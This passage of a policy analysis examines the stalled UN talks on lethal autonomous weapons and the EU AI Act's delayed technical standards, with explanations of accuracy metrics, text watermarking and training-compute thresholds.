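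| What the definition looks at | A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while the crew watches | A drone that hunts for tanks and attacks them while out of radio contact |
|---|---|---|
| The person's role: nobody takes or supervises the decision to fire | Not covered, because the crew can call it off | Covered |
| The machine's sophistication: it understands what its commanders intend and chooses its own course of action | Not covered | Not covered |
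| The task: it selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Covered | Covered |

Britain preferred to define autonomous weapons by their sophistication. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) objected that no system yet met that standard, so the definition would push the debate far into the future and ignore weapons already in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross preferred a definition based on the tasks a weapon performs. The Netherlands proposed covering only attacks that nobody could stop once they had begun, so a manufacturer might have exempted a drone by adding a way to recall it. Engineering alone could not settle the choice, because each definition exempted a different set of weapons from regulation.

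Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, wanted to begin with human control. Since 2013 it had argued for a legal duty to keep "meaningful human control" over attacks. Its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) describes the phrase as a placeholder. The phrase records an agreement that some human control is necessary and leaves states to work out how much and what kind.

The paper argues that which machines to call "autonomous weapons" is mainly a political question. Suppose that 100 types of weapon have some autonomy in choosing targets and that ten of them leave people too little control. States could call all 100 "autonomous weapons" and ban ten, or use the name only for those ten and ban them all. They would ban the same ten either way, so the principle for choosing them is what matters. For Article 36, that principle was the loss of human control.

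To make the principle usable, Article 36 proposed adding guidance to governments' legal reviews of new weapons. Reviewers would ask whether the technology is predictable, whether the commander has accurate information about the weapon and the place of attack, whether anyone can intervene in time, and who would be accountable. They would consider the answers together. A drone that attacks anything resembling a military vehicle might be acceptable for twenty minutes over empty desert, but not for two days near a town. A drone that could recognise only one model of tank might need looser limits on area and time.

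This proposal sets a goal and begins to develop a method, but does not specify how much human control is required. Article 36 accepts that its questions do not show exactly when control becomes insufficient. The United States raised a related objection in 2017, saying that no fixed minimum would suit every weapon, and preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Acheson reports that every state at the 2017 talks thought some degree of human control over weapons and the use of force was necessary, although they disagreed about its nature and which functions it should apply to. As with fairness in hiring, they agreed on a broad value but not on what it required. Still, after a week the experts agreed more on human control than on any definition of the weapon.

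### Too soon to negotiate

Several governments said in 2017 that it was too early for either approach to lead to a treaty. The Cipher Brief's *Legal Limbo Leaves Killer Robots Off-Leash* reports that the United States and Russia were among those that thought it too soon to negotiate arms control for weapons that did not yet exist. Israel said it was too early even to attempt to define the weapons, and Britain said it was too early to ban them because states had not defined them. Acheson called this a "catch-22", since the talks could move only by consensus. If Israel would not agree to a definition and Britain would not agree to a ban without one, states could not start with either.

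The American and Russian argument has some force. Negotiators who know little about a future weapon may ban something harmless or miss the real danger, and Collingridge's dilemma begins with this kind of ignorance. But whether autonomous weapons existed depended on the definition. The Red Cross's definition covered the ship's gun, which was already in service, while no existing weapon met Britain's. Saying that the weapons did not exist therefore meant taking a side in the dispute over definitions, which was supposed to be settled first. Article 36 noticed that some states were trying to write the claim that such weapons "do not exist yet" into the working definition.

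Egypt pointed out in reply that the parties to the same convention had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without first agreeing on a definition. The protocol bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and a later article defines permanent blindness, partly by a score on an eyesight test. The negotiators wrote that definition along with the ban. Algeria added that the ban had not harmed the civilian laser industry. The precedent shows that negotiations can begin without an agreed definition, but not that autonomous weapons would be as easy to define, because a blinding laser's purpose is much simpler to describe than a sufficient degree of human control.

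China, which supported a ban at the time, warned in 2017 against waiting to "build the fence after the sheep are eaten". By September 2026, countries were already developing and using weapons that could select targets and use force against them without human intervention, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report carried by Geo News. Those who had called negotiations premature had not said what would have to happen before negotiations should begin.

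### "Lethal" and "identify"

Two arguments over single words illustrate how the experts spent their time. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes both as they stood at the September 2025 session. Varella writes for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that wants a strong ban.

The official name of the subject is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and for a decade states disagreed about whether to keep "lethal". China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep the word because it was in the group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and many others wanted to drop it. They pointed out that the laws of war do not sort weapons by whether they kill. Whether a weapon kills also depends on how it is used, so the same drone might kill a crew one day and destroy an empty truck the next. A weapon that only injures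 people or wrecks buildings can still be used unlawfully.

If "lethal" limited the agreement to weapons meant to kill people, a government might have argued that it did not cover a system built to destroy radar stations, even if technicians worked in them. The chairman, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, tried to keep the word but prevent this reading. His draft defined "lethal" as having "the capacity to cause death to a person" and added that a weapon was covered even if people could use it without killing anyone. He adjusted the wording during the week, but delegations still disagreed.

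The argument about "identify" was newer and more technical. The chairman's draft described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can select and engage a target" without a human user intervening while it does so. Earlier drafts had said "identify, select and engage", and a few delegations wanted "identify" restored, but they turned out to mean different things by it.

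Before a drone that hunts for tanks takes off, officers load a target profile, which describes the shape, size and heat of the vehicles it should attack. Over the battlefield, the drone fires when its cameras find a vehicle that matches. If "identify" means recognising something that fits a profile, the drone identifies its target, and the definition covers it whether or not it includes that word. If "identify" means drawing up the profile, the officers did that, and a definition that required a weapon to identify, select and engage targets would exclude the drone.

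The ICRC warned that, on this second reading, the text would exclude many autonomous weapons that cannot create their own target profiles. On the last day the chairman offered wording from the ICRC that restored "identify" and explained its meaning in a separate paragraph. Some delegations welcomed the wording, while others wanted more discussion. France said the group risked repeating its failed attempt to define "lethal".

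These disputes over wording mattered because one reading of one verb could have exempted much of what the agreement was meant to cover. The ICRC helped by finding the ambiguity before it became law. Varella accepts that some defenders of "lethal" may have had legitimate technical reasons, though she suspects others of wanting to prolong the talks or narrow the result. Meeting transcripts will rarely show which motive a delegate had, because someone trying to delay the talks can make the same argument as someone with a real concern about scope.

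### A working characterisation and two tiers

The experts made progress partly by drafting a working description, which they called a "characterisation", and leaving the exact legal boundary to later negotiations. This suited the chairman's "rolling text", a draft that he revised from session to session starting in 2024. Its sections, which the experts called boxes, each covered a separate part of a possible agreement. The characterisation and the prohibitions were in different boxes, so describing a weapon as autonomous did not ban it.

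Diplomats call this approach "two-tier". The upper tier prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because their effects are impossible to predict or to direct at a military target. A drone that attacked whatever moved in a city would belong in this tier. The lower tier restricts the rest, probably including the ship's gun. These restrictions might limit the types of target, the area and the length of an operation, or require that an operator can switch the weapon off.

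With two tiers, a broad opening description no longer threatened to ban everything it covered, so states worried about their existing weapons had less reason to fight over it. France and several other delegations made this point in 2025. The harder question became where to draw the line between the tiers. That depends on how much human control is enough, so the experts also had to argue about the draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". They had begun with the goal and still disagreed over terms, but this disagreement was about what they wanted the rule to do.

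Even a working characterisation can quickly become outdated. SIPRI notes that the draft did not cover decision-support systems, in which AI recommends targets and a person approves them. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza. Adding them might have reopened the question of scope. A rule that began with human control would at least lead experts to ask how much control people have over these systems, because an officer who approves each recommendation after a few seconds may have very little. A rule that applies only where no person intervenes would not address this problem.

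By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. In early September 2026, the experts adopted a final report by consensus among the 128 parties. The report was not binding, but The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in more than a decade of talks.

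Others thought that the parties had given up too much to reach agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the outcome was "Consensus Without Agreement". The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that phrases about human control and protection had dropped out of the text. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The parties would decide in November whether to start negotiations.

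### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty arrived with a draft mandate that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had circulated on 23 October. Under it, negotiators would meet for fifteen days in each of the next two years to finish a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish in one year. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

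The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted a large majority on its side in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the legal news service Jurist explains that the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered autonomous weapons.

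*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Lex International, a Geneva group that has criticised the opponents of negotiations, publishes Løvold's newsletter. He plainly shares the group's view, but his record of how the text changed is specific. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they have not agreed on. The majority then made one concession after another.

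| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol, with a draft finished by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly specifying how existing law applies |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
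| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version, and the parties removed both. The adopted mandate gives the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Its contents are also undecided, and because the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions or restrictions, the instrument may not include the two tiers. Any later decision to make it binding will again need consensus.

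Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement (ICRC, 2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the Swiss statement and a news report in which campaigners described the outcome as the lowest common denominator. The Swiss have a point, because the experts may now draft a whole instrument and not just its elements. But by the end of 2028 the talks will have lasted fifteen years, and states may still not have decided whether they want a law.

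### Why the talks took so long

The parties agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in September 2026, but in November the same opponents still refused to negotiate, which suggests that the missing definition had not been the main obstacle. Their stated reasons had also changed. The United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia believed that existing law was enough, and no definition would resolve either objection. The September text may have been too vague to count as a real definition, but according to accounts of the November conference, states spent the final hours on whether they would "negotiate" at all, not on what an autonomous weapon was.

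The years of work on concepts may nevertheless have persuaded some governments. In 2017 France and Germany considered a prohibition premature and proposed a political declaration instead. In 2025 both were among the 42 states that signed a statement saying they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. This did not commit them to supporting a ban, and the use of drones in war had also changed opinions by then. Still, a text that separated the description of a weapon from its prohibition was probably easier for them to accept than a call to ban something undefined, which gives the Technical-first view some support.

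Opposition from military powers explains the outcome better. The United States and Russia doubted the need for negotiations in 2017, voted against them in October 2026 and resisted them in November, even though the definitions, the drafts and the technology had all changed over that period. DIIS observed after the 2017 meeting that states' definitions reflected their own capabilities and strategic interests, as well as their ethical views. The group of opponents varied somewhat. Geo News quotes Lex International naming India as a key opponent, but India was not among the five states that voted no in October. It is also unclear whether Russia alone was decisive. Its objections shaped the last changes on Saturday morning, but the United States might have blocked a stronger text if Russia had let it through.

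A few opponents could block a treaty only because of the consensus rule. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the 128 parties would have been enough, so the 98 states on the campaign's list could have adopted a treaty if all of them were parties and voted for it. But the parties had banned blinding lasers in 1995 and adopted another protocol in 2003 under the consensus rule, because no state blocked either one. The delay since 2017 therefore seems to have required both a small group of powerful states that did not want binding rules and a procedure that let any one of them block a treaty.

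Changing the procedure would not remove the opposition. In the 1990s, states that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines stayed in the CCW but negotiated a separate treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could do the same, or go through the General Assembly. SIPRI cautions that an agreement without the large military powers would have limited effect, and that some states value the CCW as one of the few forums where those powers still discuss arms control. A majority can get a strong rule sooner by negotiating elsewhere, but the rule would not bind some of the states most likely to build the weapons.

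The lack of a definition was a real difficulty, but a poor reason to delay negotiations. The people working on a definition found ambiguities that could have ruined a treaty, but they could have done so just as well during negotiations, as the negotiators on blinding lasers did. Governments that ask for a definition first can show they are sincere by saying what it must settle and what they will agree to once it exists. Britain's position in 2017 at least implied that a definition would change something. Israel's position, that it was too early to define the weapon at all, gave the other parties no way to satisfy it.

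## The EU AI Act and its missing standards

In Geneva, states could not agree on whether they wanted a law, but the European Union adopted one, the AI Act, in 2024. Its legislators agreed on goals for risky AI systems and set a date by which companies had to meet them. As that date approached, nobody had finished the documents that would explain how to meet those goals.

### Goals in the law, methods in the standards

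The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most uses alone. Between these are "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives examples including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for loans, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. A company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, called a provider, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, enable people to oversee it and achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".

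The Act does not specify what level is appropriate or how to measure it. European product law has worked this way since 1985, when legislators began to set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission first requests standards from two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard by consensus. Interested parties can comment on the finished draft, and then the national members vote. The Commission checks the result against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts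 of the Act the standard covers, a rule known as the presumption of conformity.

A company may comply with the Act without following the standards, but it must then justify its methods. The rules are stricter for makers of facial recognition systems, who may assess their own products only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need an outside assessor.

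### What a standard on accuracy must add

Suppose a company sells software that shortlists job applicants. The company compares three versions by testing them on 1,000 old applications, 100 of which came from suitable people.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted, out of 100 | 0 | 80 | 55 |
| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted, out of 900 | 0 | 70 | 5 |
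| Share of all decisions that are correct | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| Share of suitable applicants found | 0% | 80% | 55% |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | no shortlist | 53% | 92% |

Version C gets the most decisions right, and version A, which rejects everybody, gets almost as many right as version B. A suitable applicant would prefer version B, which finds 80 per cent of people like her. An employer with little time for interviews might prefer version C, because nearly everyone on its shortlist is worth meeting.

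The European Commission foresaw part of this problem. Its request to the standards bodies, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task its makers designed it for. The share of correct decisions, which the request calls "statistical accuracy", is one of several possible measures. Standards must require providers to select suitable measures, declare them and validate the results, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

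The committee still has to say who decides which applicants were "suitable", because a test that relies on the employer's past choices will treat old prejudices as correct answers. It also has to say how many applications the test needs, whether the company must report results separately for women or disabled people, and when a software update requires a new test. It may also set a minimum result. Only version B would pass a standard that requires software to find at least 75 per cent of suitable applicants, but if the standard only requires companies to choose a measure and declare the result, the maker of version C can advertise 95 per cent accuracy.

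A looser standard is easier to write and suits more products, while a stricter one gives applicants more protection and gives inspectors something to check. As with the filter for biology students' questions, research cannot determine whether an applicant's interest in being found outweighs an employer's interest in a short list. The legislators left this choice to the committee when they wrote "appropriate".

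The request also requires standards to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. But in the same document, the Commission describes the subject as "technically complex and novel", so the committee had to write down accepted practice in areas where little of it existed.

### Missed deadlines and a postponement

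| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards in ten areas |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the first deadline |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request with one based on the final law |
| 31 August 2025 | The standards bodies miss the second deadline |
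| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| October 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

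The first standard covers quality management, which is how a provider organises its own work. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, calls it a harmonised standard and reports that the others were still in development. The briefing does not mention a citation in the Official Journal, a separate step that follows publication by CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows the standard therefore cannot assume that it already benefits from the presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any standard for the Act.

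The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates. In its recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain the reasons for an EU law, the legislators blame the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities to enforce the Act. Sources differ on when the EU adopted the regulation. The research service gives 29 May 2026, but the European Parliament (2026) dates its own vote to 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's approval on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

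### Why the standards were late

Unsolved research problems explain some of the delay. A standard on human oversight, for instance, should ensure that the person watching a system will notice its mistakes. Experimenters can plant wrong recommendations and count how many a reviewer catches, but a result from recruiters in a quiet office may not hold for a doctor at the end of a night shift. Robustness is similarly hard to test because no set of trials covers every input a system will meet in use.

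The delay to the first standard suggests that unanswered scientific questions were not the only obstacle. The standard covers quality management, including who is responsible for testing and how a provider monitors its products after sale. Writing it required few discoveries about AI, but it still came out about eighteen months after the original deadline.

The standards bodies could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international management standard, as it stood because the Commission found that its concept of risk and its overall aim differed too much from the Act's. Experiments could not have reconciled the two approaches, because ISO's management standards usually treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people's rights. If hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants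 but the employer fills every vacancy with good staff, the applicants are harmed even though the employer may still meet its objectives.

Procedure also caused delays. The request of May 2023 was based on a draft law that Parliament and the national governments were still changing. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, soon after the final Act entered into force, but the Commission did not issue a request matching the final Act until June 2025. It then gave them about ten weeks, which can hardly have been enough for standards that needed committee consensus, public comment and a vote.

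In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems mainly with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Most of these look like drafting and coordination problems, but a requirement may also be vague because its drafters did not know what to measure.

There is less evidence about staffing. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the work requires advanced technical skills and industry experience. It also reported that groups representing consumers, workers and small firms struggle with the length and expense of standards work. The EU helps pay for this work through yearly grants averaging €1.37 million for the consumer organisation and €366,000 for the trade unions, but the grants cover all standards, not only those on AI. A lack of experts may well have slowed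 the committee, which was covering ten subjects at once, but the figures do not show by how much.

The Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as the standards, if the standards bodies fail to deliver. In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It valued the agreement of industry and social groups that a standards committee can provide. Part of the delay therefore came from leaving methods to a private committee.

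### Disputes over who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee's work and that the public could not see who was taking part. JTC 21's online document platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), all the projects in progress are confidential.

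The Commission answered with a March 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This weakens the charge of domination but does not disprove it, because the independents may include consultants, whose clients the campaigners wanted disclosed, and a count of members does not show who drafts the text. However, an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so large companies do not control every important post.

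Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply its expert groups' rules on balance and conflicts of interest. The Commission objected that these rules would exclude employees of AI companies, who know best how the systems work. Their expertise is a good reason to let them take part, but it doesn't justify concealing whom they work for.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards, even though standards bodies own the copyright and sell them (Euronews, 2024). The Commission takes the ruling to cover only standards it has already cited, because a draft has no legal effect. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, pointed out in a letter of April 2026 that the court had not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency,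 inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision, which found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work. But she stressed that transparency matters wherever people design measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had asked the Commission to improve transparency.

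The decision clears the Commission of misconduct, but it does not resolve Hadfield and Clark's objection that private committees make value choices without being accountable to the public. Outsiders can comment on a finished draft, but by then the committee may have spent two years agreeing on whether hiring software should find most of the suitable applicants or produce a reliable shortlist. Without minutes, outsiders cannot learn which alternatives the committee rejected or why.

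### The late addition of general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It assigned duties mainly according to a system's purpose, so software for sorting job applications had to meet the high-risk requirements but a chess program did not. This works badly for a model that will sort applications, write a poem or correct code, depending on what the user asks for.

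OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament and the member states were still amending the proposal. The member states' version, agreed in December 2022, would have let the Commission decide later how to apply the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Parliament wanted to write duties for their developers into the law itself. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted this and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly out of concern for European AI companies. The compromise reached in December 2023 put general-purpose models in a separate chapter. All developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than a certain amount of computation, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks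 and report serious incidents.

The chapter has applied since August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for it, and instead referred companies to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants and finished it in July 2025, less than a year after the Act entered into force. Following the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, as the research service notes, but the code provides a detailed method that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance.

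The code took much less time than the standards. It was also easier to write, since only a few companies develop the models it covers, while the high-risk rules apply to products ranging from exam software to medical devices. Even so, the comparison suggests that a government can get a usable method sooner if it accepts one with less legal force.

The episode also shows that a law can go out of date before it passes. If the EU had adopted its proposal in 2022, it would have had to reopen the Act at once or treat ChatGPT as a special case. The EU could keep its goals of protecting health, safety and rights, but it had to change the classification by purpose because it rested on an assumption about how companies would build AI. Supporters of the Technical-first view can fairly say that a few more years of observation improved the law.

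### Duties that did not wait for a method

The EU treated the duty to mark AI-generated content differently. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, although nobody had a marking method that would survive a determined attempt to remove the mark. The amending regulation gave systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

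John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a well-known method for watermarking text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before a model generates each token (a word or part of a word), software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random, for example into a green half and a red half. It then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. Readers do not notice, but somebody with the key can repeat the division and count the green ones.

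An ordinary 200-word essay will have about 100 green words by chance, usually give or take about seven. If the marked essay has 160, the odds against coincidence are more than a billion to one. If a student then asks another program to rephrase it, and only 50 of the original word pairs survive, about 40 of those 50 will still be green, as will about 75 of the 150 new ones, for a total of 115. Roughly one ordinary essay in fifty would score as high. A university that treated 115 as proof would wrongly accuse about 100 students for every 5,000 honest essays it checked, but if it required 160 it would miss the rephrased essay.

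Other kinds of marking also have weaknesses. A label in an image file disappears when someone takes a screenshot. A pattern hidden in the pixels lasts longer, but another AI model can redraw the picture without it. People who run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, can often delete the marking step. Detecting a mark also requires the right key or detector, so a teacher may need a different tool for each company's models.

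The marking duty could begin anyway because its wording allows for imperfect methods. Marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of costs and the state of the art. A provider can therefore comply with a mark that a skilled person could remove, and the duty will become more demanding as methods improve. In 2025 the Commission consulted companies and the public on guidelines and a code of practice to make the duty more specific. Under the amended Act, it may impose common rules if it finds such a code inadequate.

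The high-risk requirements also contain flexible words, such as "appropriate". But before selling a high-risk system, a provider must document and declare that the system meets them, and sometimes an assessor must agree. Without an accepted method for showing this, a cautious company cannot confidently sign the declaration. The lack of a settled test is therefore a much bigger problem for a duty to prove compliance before sale than for a duty to do what is feasible, which can work without one.

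Flexibility has a drawback. If anyone can remove the marks, they will mostly remain on content from honest or careless users, and people may come to trust unmarked content more than they should. The duty to mark content is more useful for telling customers that an advertiser's photograph is synthetic than for catching propagandists.

From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Parliament first voted for the ban in March 2026, and legislators adopted it just over three months later without waiting for any standard. No measurement is needed to apply the ban to an app made to undress people in photographs. A general image generator is covered if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards,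 so an inspector who gets three forbidden pictures from 10,000 attempts will still need to know whether that is too many.

### Two readings of the delay

Critics of the Act can say that the EU enacted goals before companies could meet them. A company that prepared early for August 2026 had to guess what the standards would require, then learned in July that it need not have hurried, while a company that did nothing lost nothing by waiting. That experience may discourage both from preparing early for December 2027.

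In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only bought the EU time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, good standards will clarify those demands but not reduce them.

The delay also hurts people whom the Act would have protected, and for some of them it may last well beyond 2027. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date unless its design changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that the provider may also keep selling new copies of the same model. Hiring software launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting the accuracy requirement, while a rival launched in January 2028 would have to meet it. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.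 Every month of postponement adds products to the exempt group and gives companies a reason to release software early and then avoid significant design changes. Goals-first supporters warn that waiting leads to this kind of lock-in.

Defenders of the Act reply that without it nobody would have started writing the standards. The dates partly support them, since CEN and CENELEC set up their committee two months after the Commission proposed the law. But ISO was already working on AI standards and would probably have published ISO/IEC 42001 without any European law. It is more accurate to say that, without the Act, companies and engineers would have written standards for their own purposes. The Act gave the European committee a different purpose, protecting people from harm, and gave the Commission a reason to reject a standard that did not serve that purpose.

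Both readings fit the evidence, because one concerns when the duties start and the other concerns the goals. The EU could have enacted the same goals in 2024 and delayed the duties until the methods existed. The European Commission suggested something close to this in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The high-risk duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on a final date if they never were.

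Parliament preferred fixed dates because they are predictable. It adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. If a law instead begins only when its standards are ready, companies with experts on the committee can postpone their own duties by working slowly. A fixed date removes that incentive as long as companies believe it will hold, and the EU has now moved the date once. The date would be more credible if the Commission prepared common specifications in advance, because the committee would then know that it could lose control of the text by delaying.

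### How the first standards could become hard to change

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that the first standards will set precedents that are hard to reverse. The amended Act gives reason to expect this, because it instructs the Commission to request further standards for companies that must obey both the AI Act and older product laws, such as those on medical devices or toys. According to the recitals, these should build on the harmonised standards already cited for the AI Act. Until machinery has AI standards of its own, the AI Act standards will also give a presumption of conformity under the machinery law. If the first standard on accuracy lets each company choose its own measure, later standards may copy that approach, and assessors will train on it.

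A standard written for software that ranks job applicants might test one decision at a time. That method could miss problems with AI agents, which carry out tasks with several steps on a user's behalf. An agent could search for candidates, write to them, arrange interviews and reject some along the way. Each step might pass the test while the whole process still excluded suitable people. By the time the committee wanted to test whole processes, the older method might be hard to replace.

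Standards are still easier to correct than the Act. Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard that does not meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. These safeguards work better against a plainly defective standard than against one that was reasonable in 2026 but has since been overtaken by a better option.

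## Training computation as a legal threshold

The AI Act leaves most measurements to standards committees, but its chapter on general-purpose models sets a numerical limit. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs) to train it. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Policymakers use the term "compute threshold" for an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model.

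President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The order is no longer in force, but state laws have adopted the same number, beginning with California's SB 53 in 2025.

### Why lawmakers chose computation

Legislators wanted extra duties for models that might be dangerous, but they had no reliable test of danger, and dangerous abilities can be tested only once a model exists. They could measure computation, however, and a developer can estimate it before training begins because it has to reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act's recitals give this reason for expecting companies to know in advance that they will cross the threshold.

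Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need a lot of electricity and equipment, and the companies that supply chips or rent out data centres can see who is using them. In 2023, models trained with more computation generally performed better. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler add in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that computation is expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a written exemption.

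### Estimating the computation

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token the model reads, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter then takes about four more operations.

A company that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would use an estimated 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25, FLOP. That is more than three times the European threshold but just over a third of the Californian one. With the same number of parameters, the company would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is close to this example, and the research group Epoch AI estimates its training computation at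 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

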